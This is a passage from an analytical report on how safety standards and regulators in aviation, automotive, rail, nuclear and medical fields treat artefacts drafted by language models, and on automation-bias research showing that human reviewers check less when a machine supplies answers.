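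Conventional test generators have a similar problem. They also derive parts of a test from existing code, according to eeNews Europe's *How AI impacts the qualification of safety critical automotive software*. A test based on the code shows what the software does, which helps engineers notice later changes, but it can't show whether the software meets the requirement.

An engineer who read the faulty test beside the requirement would see that 250 is not in the requirement. The team can also plant errors in a copy of the software and see whether the tests fail. If the team reads the tests beside the requirements, plants errors and measures coverage, the company has a good case for using the model without qualifying it. Reading 200 tests at three minutes each takes ten hours, which is probably less time than writing them would take. The coverage tool may itself need qualification, since nobody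 recounts the lines by hand, but its output is the same every time and testers can check it against the right answer.

### A model that drafts the hazard list

The company also asks the model for a hazard list. The model returns 40 correct rows but omits one hazard. After an aircraft lands, heat takes several minutes to spread from the brake discs to the sensor, so the first readings are too low. A crew in a hurry could see a safe temperature, start another take-off, and be unable to stop if they had to abandon it.

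ISO 26262 gives the clearest answer because its tool rules apply to any activity the standard requires, including hazard analysis. A missing hazard can lead to an error in the product, so the model counts as having an impact. Engineers who check the 40 rows might think of the delayed heat from experience. But without evidence of how often reviewers notice such gaps, the company can't claim even medium confidence that they will catch one, so the model is rated TCL3.

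The company can get down to TCL1 if its engineers do a full hazard analysis of their own and use the model's list only to look for extra hazards. Omissions from the list then do no harm, because nobody relies on it being complete. This may well improve the analysis, but it doesn't save the engineers any work.

The other two standards fit worse. DO-178C covers software, and the hazard analysis of an aircraft comes earlier, under standards such as ARP4761. That analysis determines the software's integrity level, which determines how thoroughly the company must qualify its tools. If the model left out the most serious hazard, the company might assign the software too low a level and then hold its tools to too low a standard. In IEC 61508, the examples of T1 tools include requirements tools that generate no code, so a company could put the model in T1, the least demanding class. But a missing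 hazard leads to a missing requirement and then to missing code, which is a reason to choose T3.

| Use of the model | DO-178C and DO-330 | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests, with review, planted errors and coverage | No qualification | TCL1 | T2, with the checks as safeguards |
| Unit tests, with coverage only | TQL-5, or TQL-4 in some cases | TCL2 or TCL3 | T2, with a known weakness |
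| Hazard list, with a review of its rows | Not a software process | TCL3 | T1 or T3, depending on the reading |
| Hazard list, only to add to the engineers' own | Not a software process | TCL1 | No reliance on the list being complete |

An assessor might disagree with some of these entries, particularly in the last column.

If the company tries to qualify the model at TCL3, most of the usual methods fail. A record of successful use covers only the model versions the company has used. Evaluating how the supplier developed the model requires records that the AI laboratory probably won't share, and no laboratory is known to have developed a general-purpose model under a car safety standard. The company can still test the model on past products and count the hazards it misses, but the test can only include hazards that somebody has already found. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the model misses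 fewer than one in 100 requires 300 known hazards without a miss, or about eight products with 40 hazards each. Even a model that misses one in 100 would omit at least one hazard from about a third of 40-hazard lists.

A new version of the model would need the whole test again. Seres, head of product development at Astra Labs, considers qualification under DO-330 "currently not feasible for LLMs". His company sells an alternative, but the arithmetic supports his view for any task where the main danger is an omission.

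### Aviation and space

EASA applied the old rule to AI in its paper for the Asia-Pacific conference of September 2026. It wrote that a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If an approved organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This rule would allow the generated unit tests. EASA didn't say whether "fully" verifying an output includes checking for missing rows, which matters a lot for the hazard list.

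EASA offered the paper as a contribution to international discussion, so it isn't binding. The agency's formal work is further along for AI that operates in aviation than for AI that writes engineering artefacts. The November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, is not yet a rule, and the June 2026 guidance is still a draft. EASA calls the draft the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap and says a period of consolidation will follow. A second rulemaking proposal was due in 2026, but EASA's September list of recent work doesn't include one.

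In December 2025, Stoppa, Katabathula and Frank observed in *Evaluation of an AI-aided Document Framework for Certification* that EASA's roadmap didn't yet mention guidelines for using AI in development work that has to meet certification rules. They are building a database of aviation regulations for AI tools at the German Aerospace Center. They also think the industry is unlikely to adopt aviation language models seriously until there are good ways to measure them. EASA's single paragraph of September 2026 starts to fill the gap in the guidance.

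The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* warns that generated content can be inaccurate, misleading or entirely false. It holds companies responsible for their products and for demonstrating compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created". The FAA did not write its existing regulations with AI in mind, but it considers them general enough to apply. The roadmap is a plan rather than a regulation, but on this point it only restates a responsibility companies already have.

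One of the FAA's principles is to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer and never as a human. The FAA argues that describing AI as a colleague makes it unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. By the same reasoning, a company could not name a model as the person who answers for a hazard analysis or as the reviewer who approves it.

The FAA is otherwise fairly optimistic. It suggests that language models might eventually handle software testing and requirements tracing with more assurance than people achieve by hand, because people also make mistakes. It acknowledges that models can invent material, and it made research on these uses a high priority. The comparison with human error is fair, but the roadmap contains no measurements of how well models or people do this work.

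According to Urban Air Mobility News, the FAA also expected to issue a policy statement towards the end of 2024 asking applicants to disclose any use of AI in their systems or in developing documents, and to discuss a certification path early. With that disclosure, an official who knows that a model wrote a hazard table can ask who searched for the hazards.

European space projects follow a family of standards called ECSS. Seres proposed in his talk that a project declare any use of language models in its software product assurance plan, trace every generated artefact, and record whether a person has reviewed it. This is a supplier's proposal, not an official position, and Astra Labs sells software for doing this. But the proposal follows from the tool rule, because a company can't show that it checked all of a model's output if it doesn't know which documents the model wrote.

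*Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a topic in NASA's software engineering handbook, recommends that NASA projects limit AI to uses that are not safety-critical unless the appropriate authority approves a documented safety case and risk controls. Most of the text concerns AI that a project builds or operates, but it also covers AI tools that help with assurance, such as those that search code for defects. Assurance staff must validate both how the project uses such a tool and what the tool finds.

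NASA also wants projects to measure whether human oversight works, for example by recording how often people override the AI and how long they spend on a task. These figures would be useful for generated artefacts, but they can be hard to interpret. If engineers accept 400 generated hazard rows without changing any, the model may be very good, or the engineers may have stopped reading the rows.

### Railways, cars and factories

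The most specific draft is an amendment to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, which uses the same three tool classes as IEC 61508. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces part of the draft, which the European standards body CENELEC sent to its members in April 2026 for comment by 26 June. CENELEC plans to publish the amendment in April 2027. It adds guidance on AI but no new technical requirements.

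CENELEC's draft would make clear that the table of software design techniques in EN 50716 doesn't directly apply to support tools or to the production of source code. Some readers had taken the table's restrictive entry on AI to cover tools as well. AI tools can belong to any of the three tool classes, and the draft gives examples of what generative AI can do, such as writing code from a specification, creating test cases from requirements, and comparing test results with the expected ones. Comparing results would need particular care, because a model that wrongly reports a match hides a failed test.

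CENELEC also addresses tools that depend on an evolving model or online service. The company should record and manage the versions, possibly with the supplier's help, and consider how to reproduce the results years later, for instance by keeping a local copy. A railway company can keep a local copy of an open-weight model. With a rented model, it can save the prompts and answers, but it may not be able to run the same model again after the supplier withdraws it.

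ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's document on AI, gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods, according to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*. Carmakers therefore have to use the tool rules in ISO 26262, as suppliers already do. *Tool qualification for high risk AI applications*, an article by the tool qualification company Validas, recommends using that standard to classify and qualify the whole chain of tools used to develop an AI system.

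NVIDIA's *Applying AI to safety critical product development* (2026) describes an AI reviewer for the software requirements of DriveOS, the company's operating system for cars. NVIDIA presents the reviewer as a tool classified under ISO 26262. In the longer term, NVIDIA aims to have AI generate artefacts too, with AI reviewers checking them and people overseeing both. A requirements reviewer, like a hazard list, can fail by leaving something out, so its confidence level should depend on whether engineers still review every requirement or only the ones it flags.

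For industrial equipment, the important draft is ISO/IEC 22440, a technical specification on AI and functional safety. The scope of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* covers the use of AI to design and develop safety functions. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), a set of slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, points to an annex on classifying and qualifying AI tools. If the published version keeps the annex, it could settle whether a model that drafts hazard lists belongs in class T1 or T3. The specification isn't finished; ISO/IEC records that comments and voting on a draft of its third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

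Some practitioners doubt that the current standards allow generated code at all. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a July 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, gives the "quick answer" that code developed by a language model can't satisfy the standards under discussion, which include IEC 61508. That is stricter than the tool rule alone, which would seem to allow the code if a company reviewed and tested it fully. But IEC 61508 also has requirements for how people design software, and checking the result afterwards may not satisfy them.

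### Nuclear power

US reactor developers must apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence, and the federal government wants the process to go much faster. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) reports that licensing the NuScale reactor took roughly seven years and cost $500 million. The targets are now a year and a half, set by an executive order, and $10 million, suggested by an industry research institute. Dave's team studied more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications and found that most of the exchange between applicants and the NRC consists of NRC questions, audits and requests for confirmation. A discrepancy between two chapters, such as different figures for the reactor's power, can start another round.

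*The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes a trial by the Department of Energy (DOE), which promotes nuclear power but doesn't license commercial reactors. Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, turned preliminary safety documents for a generic gas-cooled reactor into a 208-page chapter of a license application. This took about a day, and DOE says a team would normally need four to six weeks. The tool retrieves passages from source documents and cites them. Experts wrote instructions for each step, including checks the tool runs on its own output.

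An expert who reviewed the chapter said it was consistent with a "Revision 0" document, or first draft. DOE's spokesperson said that gaps in the chapter came from the preliminary source documents, not from a failure of the tool. Gordian also found missing and inconsistent information in those documents. Finding such problems could be valuable, because a mismatch between chapters can lead to months of questions.

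The trial also showed that Gordian had trouble telling a safety limit from an operating range. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reactor normally runs at between 700 and 750°C and must never exceed 800°C. If the chapter gave 800°C as the top of the operating range, operators could run the plant right up to the limit with no margin for a fault. The source documents contain both the limit and the range, so a citation would lead to a real page and the mistake could look well supported.

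The time saving is also smaller than it sounds because the comparison covers only drafting. At 15 minutes a page, one expert would need 52 hours to check the chapter, and a chapter with errors like these needs at least that much care. DOE plans to use AI for first drafts and move its experts to refining and reviewing them. It claims only that such tools could one day help speed up the commercial deployment of reactors. Its next steps include a tool for documenting and resolving discrepancies and a formal working group with NRC, so the trial doesn't show that NRC would accept a chapter like this.

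Models have uses at operating plants too. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* (2025) covers drafting requests to amend a plant's licence. Slides on NRC's website propose using AI for the screening analysis that US law requires to determine whether an operator needs NRC's approval before changing a plant. The slides recommend the same safeguards for AI as for people, namely a self-check, a peer check and independent verification. These safeguards matter more here than for a licence application, because if the analysis wrongly indicates that no approval is needed, NRC won't examine the change before the operator makes it.

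The NRC has said little about how it would judge an application written by a model. In February 2025, an agency official said that the regulations were flexible enough to adapt to AI, but that it was harder to verify whether people could explain and interpret it, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). At the time, the NRC was considering whether to write a single guide for both its staff and applicants. Its page *Super Intelligence*, titled with the term that a September 2026 executive order prescribes for AI, mentions a public workshop on 15 September about the agency's own uses of AI and about regulatory questions. The page sets no rule for model-drafted documents.

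Critics want to ban the practice. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that generative AI is inaccurate and will bring more mistakes into licensing. It also points out that licensing exists to make operators demonstrate that they control the risks and take responsibility for them. The argument about responsibility is stronger, because an operator that hasn't done the analysis may not understand its own plant. The confusion over safety limits supports the argument about mistakes, but human drafts contain mistakes too, and nobody has published a comparison. A ban would also rule out using a model to find inconsistencies in documents that people wrote. Faster drafting is worrying when combined with shorter review, and the targets that Dave describes encourage both.

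Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has tested how to regulate AI other than language models, in a seven-month project with industry on computer vision and data classification (ONR, 2026). CND Salisbury's *AI & Nuclear Regulation* (2025), a campaign group's summary of an article in New Civil Engineer, reports that ONR was considering "AI-enhanced drafting" of safety assessments as part of a review of its assessment principles. A strategy from the Nuclear Institute, a professional body, proposes guidance on using generative AI for technical documents and safety case support, and a joint group of companies and regulators to keep the guidance up to date. These are so far only a review and a proposal, so a British operator still has to meet the ordinary requirements for a safety case.

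### Medical devices and drugs

The infusion pump comes under a broader rule. Since February 2026, FDA's quality regulation for device makers has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. The standard requires a company to validate the software it uses in its quality system, in proportion to the risk, and to validate it again after changes where appropriate. This binding requirement could well cover a model that drafts the pump's hazard table, although the standard doesn't mention language models. Omissions would pose the same difficulty as for the brake monitor.

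For drugs, the agency published draft guidance on AI in January 2025. Under it, a company would judge a model's credibility for a particular question by how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The draft excluded AI that only helps to write a submission, as long as this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. The same distinction would be useful for devices, since deciding which rows go into a hazard table can affect patients far more than correcting its grammar.

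### Authorities use the models too

Regulators have the same reasons as companies to want help with long documents. NRC's September 2025 strategy lists uses for generative AI, some still under development, that include reviewing licence renewals and applications to raise a plant's power. In January 2026, NRC listed its tests of ChatGPT Enterprise and Google's Gemini as "pre-deployment". The tests covered drafting and summarising non-sensitive information. EASA lets its staff use language models for corporate purposes. FAA's *Generative AI Tools and Services* (October 2024) sets rules for its employees, and an FAA board approves software before staff may use it.

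No single person can read and remember everything about a modern aircraft's design, so FAA's roadmap suggests that one model might someday review all the material and point out gaps in the safety reports. This would suit a model better than writing the reports, provided that officials treat its findings as additions to their own review. If they read only the passages it flags, they are relying on it not to have missed problems in the rest, and by EASA's reasoning the authority should then qualify its own tool.

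Applicants also need to know how an authority reached its decision. Autonomy Global's *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI* considers a drone operator who uses AI to apply for an exemption from FAA rules, and an FAA that uses AI to review the application. The reviewing model might misapply an order or cite the wrong guidance, and the process has no way to correct this on the spot. The article argues that applicants have a right to know when AI has shaped a refusal and what the FAA asked it to do. Complaints are less likely when the model misses a problem than when it contributes to a wrongful refusal, because the applicant has no reason to object and the people under the drone don't know about the problem. In its September paper, EASA advised authorities to first find out where safety-related work already uses AI, including in their own offices.

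## Why do competent engineers accept arguments they have not checked?

Certifiers allow generated artefacts mainly if a qualified person checks them. But people check less when a machine has given them an answer. In one experiment, students followed a computer's wrong instructions although they knew that it made mistakes and that the gauges beside it were always right. Pilots and doctors have made similar errors. This tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its silence, instead of looking for information oneself is called automation bias. Competent people are prone to it because skipping a check usually saves time and does no harm.

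### Errors of omission and commission

In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it. Suppose the maker of the infusion pump has a language model read 400 supporting documents and list those that need attention. The model lists 12 but leaves out the report on the monitor's 500 trials, so the reviewing engineer never opens that report and never learns that the testers used only fresh batteries.

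In an error of commission, a person follows the machine although other information contradicts it. For example, the model writes that the monitor is independent of the motor controller, and the engineer approves the sentence even though the circuit drawing in the same file shows that both read the same flow sensor. An engineer who doubted that sentence would know which drawing to open, but if she doubted the list of 12 documents, she would have to sample the other 388 to find the problem.

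### Why the checking stops

*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) applies research on automation bias from medicine, aviation and defence to nuclear safety review. The best-known cause of this bias is a long run of correct answers. People watch a machine less closely while it works well, and they learn that checking rarely finds an error. Stein points out that an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time may do the most harm after its users have learned this.

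A more accurate model can therefore improve the hazard analysis less than expected. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a model gets 50 hazard rows wrong in every 1,000. The engineers are used to finding mistakes on most pages and catch 80 per cent of them, so ten get through. A newer model gets only ten rows wrong, but the engineers now read quickly and catch 20 per cent, so eight get through. The newer model makes a fifth as many mistakes, but the reviewed analysis contains almost as many as before.

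The first description of a problem also limits where people look next, an effect Stein calls hypothesis narrowing. If a model's draft attributes over-infusion to software faults, an engineer may carefully examine every software fault and never consider that gravity could empty the bag.

Good writing may also make reviewers less careful, because it used to be a fair sign that the author knew the subject. Stein warns that a wrong finding is more likely to mislead reviewers if it looks complete and authoritative. This seems likely, but most experiments on automation bias used short instructions or diagnoses, so they can't show how much fluent prose adds to the bias.

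Shared responsibility is another cause. A safety argument may pass from the engineer who prompted the model to a colleague, an independent assessor and a certifier, and each may assume that one of the others has opened the test report. If three reviewers work independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of catching a fault, at least one of them will catch it 94 per cent of the time. If each is less careful because of the other two, and the individual chance falls to 20 per cent, the three together catch it only 49 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 60 per cent for one reviewer who believes that nobody else will look.

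Relying on a machine can be rational, since no reviewer has time to trace every claim in a large safety case to its evidence. An engineer who stops making a check that has found nothing in 200 attempts is being sensible if a mistake would waste an afternoon's work, but not if it could kill a patient. She can't tell from 200 good results which kind of mistake the next one will be.

### Experiments in flight simulators

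*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work from the 1990s, describes an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the right button. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and map were always correct.

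Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly. It said nothing about six others and gave a wrong instruction for the remaining six.

| Type of event | Number of events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid was wrong | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

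The students still did better on average with the aid, so a company that measured only average performance would be pleased with it. All of the harm came from the 12 events where the aid failed. Those events matter most in safety work, because the hazards that models tend to leave out are rare ones that engineers may not think of either.

The students with the aid underestimated it, guessing that it announced 81 per cent of events when the true figure was 94 per cent, but they still didn't look at the gauges often enough. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" may therefore change what engineers believe about a model without changing how they work.

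Skitka's second experiment tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group also learned about errors of omission and commission. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

Neither the word "Verify" nor the order to check made a significant difference, and pairs did no better than individuals. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, which may have reduced the benefit of having a partner, though second reviewers in real companies have other work to do too. The experiment had 48 pairs, which may be too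 few to reveal a small benefit.

A third experiment examined why people make errors of commission. Seventy students read about an aircraft in trouble, where the computer indicated that one engine was on fire and the gauges indicated that the other was failing. The researchers told them how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would shut down. This time the students mostly chose the more reliable source, and on average they did not favor the computer. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably never looked at the gauges, since people who saw both readings side by side weighed them sensibly.

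If the same holds for engineers, a citation in a safety argument protects a reader only if she opens the cited document. An engineer who saw "the monitor is independent" next to the circuit drawing might well notice that the monitor shares a sensor with the system it monitors, but in most safety cases the drawing is in another file.

Students working for course credit are weak evidence of how professionals behave, but pilots made the same kinds of error. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of modern airliners through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. According to Stein, some pilots in this research had said beforehand that they wouldn't shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, but did so in the simulator.

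### Professionals with wrong advice

Much of the evidence on professionals who have time to think comes from studies of doctors. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) reports a randomised trial in 13 US states. More than 450 clinicians took part, according to MDedge. Each saw nine descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease (HealthDay, 2023). Two of the descriptions came without an AI prediction, to show how well the clinicians did alone.

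The AI was a diagnostic program, not a language model. An ordinary version raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it also explained its predictions. A version with a systematic bias lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations, which was not a significant difference. Going by the figures without explanations, a hospital that used the biased version for one case in five and the ordinary version for the rest would gain almost no accuracy from the AI.

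Many people hope that explanations will let users see when an AI is wrong, so this result is discouraging for safety arguments, which consist entirely of explanation. A reviewer can test more of a written argument than of a diagnostic program's explanation, because she can follow each step to its evidence. But the clinicians also had the patient's details and didn't use them well enough to reject the bad predictions.

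Language models can have a similar effect on professionals outside medicine. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and his colleagues gave business problems to 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did most of the work faster and better. But the researchers included one problem that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong, because the solution depended on details in interview notes as well as figures in a spreadsheet. On that problem, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer than those without it. Reviewers of a safety case face many such problems, because a claim that looks well supported in one document may be undermined by another.

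A more recent trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), found much less harm. In it, 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult kidney cases. Those in the AI group wrote down their own diagnoses, saw a suggestion from GPT-5, and could then change their answers. Their first three diagnoses included the right one in 57.5 per cent of cases, compared with 37.2 per cent for clinicians who had no AI. Of 69 answers that were right at first, clinicians changed only one to a wrong answer after a wrong suggestion.

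That is far better than the result with the biased diagnostic program, but one in 69 probably understates the risk. The 69 appear to be all the answers in the AI group that were right at first, including those where GPT-5 was right too. Correct advice can't mislead a clinician, so the rate when GPT-5 was wrong was probably higher. The clinicians had also committed to a diagnosis before they saw the suggestion, which may have protected them.

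Other recent trials with language models have produced mixed results. Bentegeac and colleagues describe a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a model improved doctors' diagnoses by two points, which was not statistically significant, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who worked with an AI reached 82 or 85 per cent accuracy, against 75 per cent with conventional resources. These averages can hide the pattern that Skitka found, because they combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong.

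The experiment closest in form to document review used members of the public. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers each check ten tables from company reports to see whether an AI had copied the greenhouse gas figures correctly. Workers who had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error flagged fewer errors and accepted more wrong figures.

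Safety reviews have the same imbalance on a larger scale. Accepting a generated row takes one click, while rejecting it can mean writing a comment, finding the source document and arguing with the project team before a deadline. Bonus payments for accuracy made no meaningful difference in the experiment. The version of *Bias in the Loop* in the Harvard Data Science Review reports that it also didn't matter whether the AI's first three answers were all right or all wrong. This suggests that a few early successes aren't enough to make people careless, although ten tables can't show what happens after months of successes.

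### Who checks more, and who trusts too little

Stein cites systematic reviews which found that experts are generally less vulnerable than novices, though they still make both kinds of error. The size of the advantage varies. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, qualified radiographers were more accurate than students whether the AI was right or wrong, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The participants used their own devices and could see only one image at a time, which may have kept the radiographers from using all their skill.

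Expertise also has to match the subject. A pump's hazard list covers both its software and how nurses load it, and a software engineer with 20 years of experience may know no more than a novice about how nurses load it.

People also tend to check automation more when they feel personally responsible for how they use it. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes simulated flights by students and commercial pilots. In both groups, those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so this doesn't prove that making someone accountable would have the same effect. When Mosier and colleagues tried to make airline pilots feel accountable, it had no significant effect on their performance. Stein, however, cites a later experiment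 in which personal accountability reduced both kinds of error, while a duty to follow procedures didn't give the same protection. Signing a form could create personal accountability or only a procedural duty, depending on whether the engineer expects to be asked what she checked.

Attitudes to AI made more difference than age, sex or other demographic factors in the greenhouse gas experiment. Workers who were sceptical of AI found more errors and were more accurate overall. A company may therefore catch more errors by giving generated safety arguments to its most sceptical engineers, but sceptics can also ignore good advice. Ignoring good advice made clinicians less accurate in the kidney trial, where they corrected only 85 of the 178 answers that they had first got wrong and GPT-5 had got right. GPT-5 alone got 77.1 per cent of the cases right, nearly 20 points more than the clinicians who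 had its suggestions.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, also describe a case involving the US Navy's AEGIS combat system in which bias against an automated system caused harm. Thomas and Wagner treat both unwarranted rejection and over-reliance as risks in safety engineering.

Scepticism is more useful when the model writes an argument than when it criticises one. An engineer who wrongly rejects a model's argument has to write one herself, which wastes time but may improve her understanding. If she wrongly rejects a model's objection, she may leave a hazard in the product.

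### Does slow review make a difference?

None of the people in these experiments was a safety engineer reviewing a generated safety argument. Most had minutes or seconds to decide, while an engineer may spend weeks on a safety case and a nuclear licence can take years. Stein says direct evidence from AI-assisted nuclear review is limited because regulators have only begun to use such tools. How far the results apply to safety engineers is therefore partly a matter of judgement.

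Stein sees some advantages in slow review. Reviewers don't have to act on instinct, and nuclear regulators usually have several layers of review, each of which may catch what the last one missed. Reviewers also have to give written reasons for their decisions, which makes them engage with the evidence and lets others challenge their reasoning. This protection disappears if a reviewer copies the AI's reasoning into the record.

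Some dangers also develop too slowly for a one-hour experiment to reveal. After two years with a tool that has nearly always been right, reviewers may take it as evidence that nothing is wrong when the tool flags nothing. Staff who no longer do routine checks by hand may lose the skill, and those who joined after the tool arrived may never acquire it. The regulator could then process as many applications as before but no longer be able to tell when the tool had failed. Layers of review may not help much if the people in each layer rely on the others or on the same AI summary.

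Skitka's students often failed to check the aid, even though they only had to glance at a gauge. A safety engineer may need half a day to trace one claim through three documents, so she has a much stronger reason to skip the check. But she also has training, a professional duty and the knowledge that lives depend on her work, none of which a student in a simulator has.

Stein's paper contains no experiment, and he describes its purpose as anticipating problems before they become routine. His best-supported warning is about the loss of attention, which researchers have observed in many fields. His claim that review will get worse over the years is plausible but needs a study that follows the same reviewers over that time. He proposes controls including regular practice without AI and blind tests with planted errors, which would also provide some of the missing data.

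Slow decisions have failed in this way before. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system that didn't use AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Prosecutions are slow and involve lawyers and courts, and there was substantial evidence that the system was at fault. People still found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters had committed theft and fraud.

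Organisations can also train their staff not to check. Stein describes the US Army's Patriot missile system, whose operators shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, killing three people, after the system classified the aircraft as threats. A later analysis found unwarranted trust in those classifications and too little emphasis in training on verifying them independently. It attributed the problem to development, training and culture as well as the crews. An engineering company could create the same problem by giving its reviewers one afternoon to approve 400 generated hazard rows.

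### An unchecked safety case from before language models

Safety engineers accepted unchecked arguments long before machines could write them. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot duct. The aircraft's safety case, which BAE Systems had drawn up for the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years, should have dealt with this danger.

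A 2009 independent review by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the best chance to prevent the accident. BAE Systems had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified". Neither the ministry's project team nor QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, checked the work properly. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

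Like people who show automation bias, these people stopped checking after a long record of success, and each organisation relied on the others. It wasn't automation bias in the strict sense, because no computer had offered them an answer. A careful reader of the Nimrod file could at least have seen the words "open" and "unclassified" and asked why the work was unfinished. A language model asked to complete the same file could have filled each of those gaps with a plausible sentence.

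## Does it matter whether the engineer or the model works first?

The order probably matters most when the engineer knows the product better than the model does. If she reads the model's hazard list before making her own, she may stop looking for hazards it leaves out. The loss was estimated at 17 percentage points in one published calculation, but that calculation uses assumed numbers and contains mistakes. The experiments on order have involved doctors and vets rather than safety engineers.

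### Four ways to divide a hazard analysis

The infusion pump company could divide its hazard analysis between engineers and a language model in four ways:

- Model drafts: the model writes the hazard table from the design documents, and an engineer checks and corrects it.
- Working apart: the engineers and the model each analyse the pump without seeing the other's results, and a lead engineer merges them.
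- Formatting only: the engineers find and judge the hazards, and the model puts the rows into the company's template and cross-references them to the requirements.
- Engineer first: an engineer finishes her own table, then gives it to the model and asks what is missing.

Siddique compares these arrangements and calls the one in which the model drafts first the unexamined default in current research. It is appealing because the model does most of the writing.

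An engineer who once saw a bag empty through an open clamp would probably list that hazard if she started from a blank page, but she might not think of it while correcting 40 generated rows about software and motors. If she works first, her row is already in the table when the model starts. Shentu and Trapp built an assistant of this kind, which suggests further causes for a fault tree that an engineer is drawing.

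### The competence shadow

Siddique uses the term "competence shadow" for the way a generated analysis narrows an engineer's thinking. To estimate the size of this effect, Siddique supposes that an engineer working alone finds 85 per cent of a product's hazards and a model finds 65 per cent. If the engineer searched just as well after reading the model's draft, she would find 85 per cent of the 35 per cent that the model missed, and together they would find 94.8 per cent of the hazards. Siddique then reduces the engineer's contribution in four steps.

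| What happens to the engineer | Share of her ability she keeps | Hazards found together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All | 94.8% |
| The draft limits where she looks | 0.8 | 88.8% |
| Most of her effort goes into checking the model's rows | 0.3 | 72.1% |
| She drops some findings that disagree with the model | 0.7 | 70.0% |
| Her manager cuts the time from 40 hours to 24 | 0.6 | 68.0% |

Multiplying the four shares gives 0.10, so the engineer keeps a tenth of her ability to find what the model missed. Out of 100 hazards, the model finds 65 and misses 35. She would normally find about 30 of those 35, but now finds only three. Together they find 68, compared with 85 if she had worked alone.

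As a formula, the share found is *m* + (1 − *m*) × *s* × *h*, where *m* is the model's share, *h* is the engineer's, and *s* is how much of her ability she keeps. Drafting first does no harm if this comes to at least *h*, which requires

*m* ≥ *h*(1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *sh*).

Siddique gives this threshold as 74 per cent, which appears to be an arithmetic error. With *h* = 0.85 and *s* = 0.1008, the formula gives 84 per cent. If the model found 74 per cent of the hazards, it and the engineer together would find only 76 per cent, well below what she finds alone. The model has to be almost as good as the engineer because she adds so little to its draft.

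The other arrangements have their own formulas. For working apart, Siddique assumes that 30 per cent of hazards are ones that everybody finds or everybody misses, and that everybody misses 40 per cent of those. That puts 12 per cent of all hazards out of reach. Nobody finds one of the other hazards only if three engineers and the model all miss it separately, so the share found is

1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 = 0.879, or about 88 per cent.

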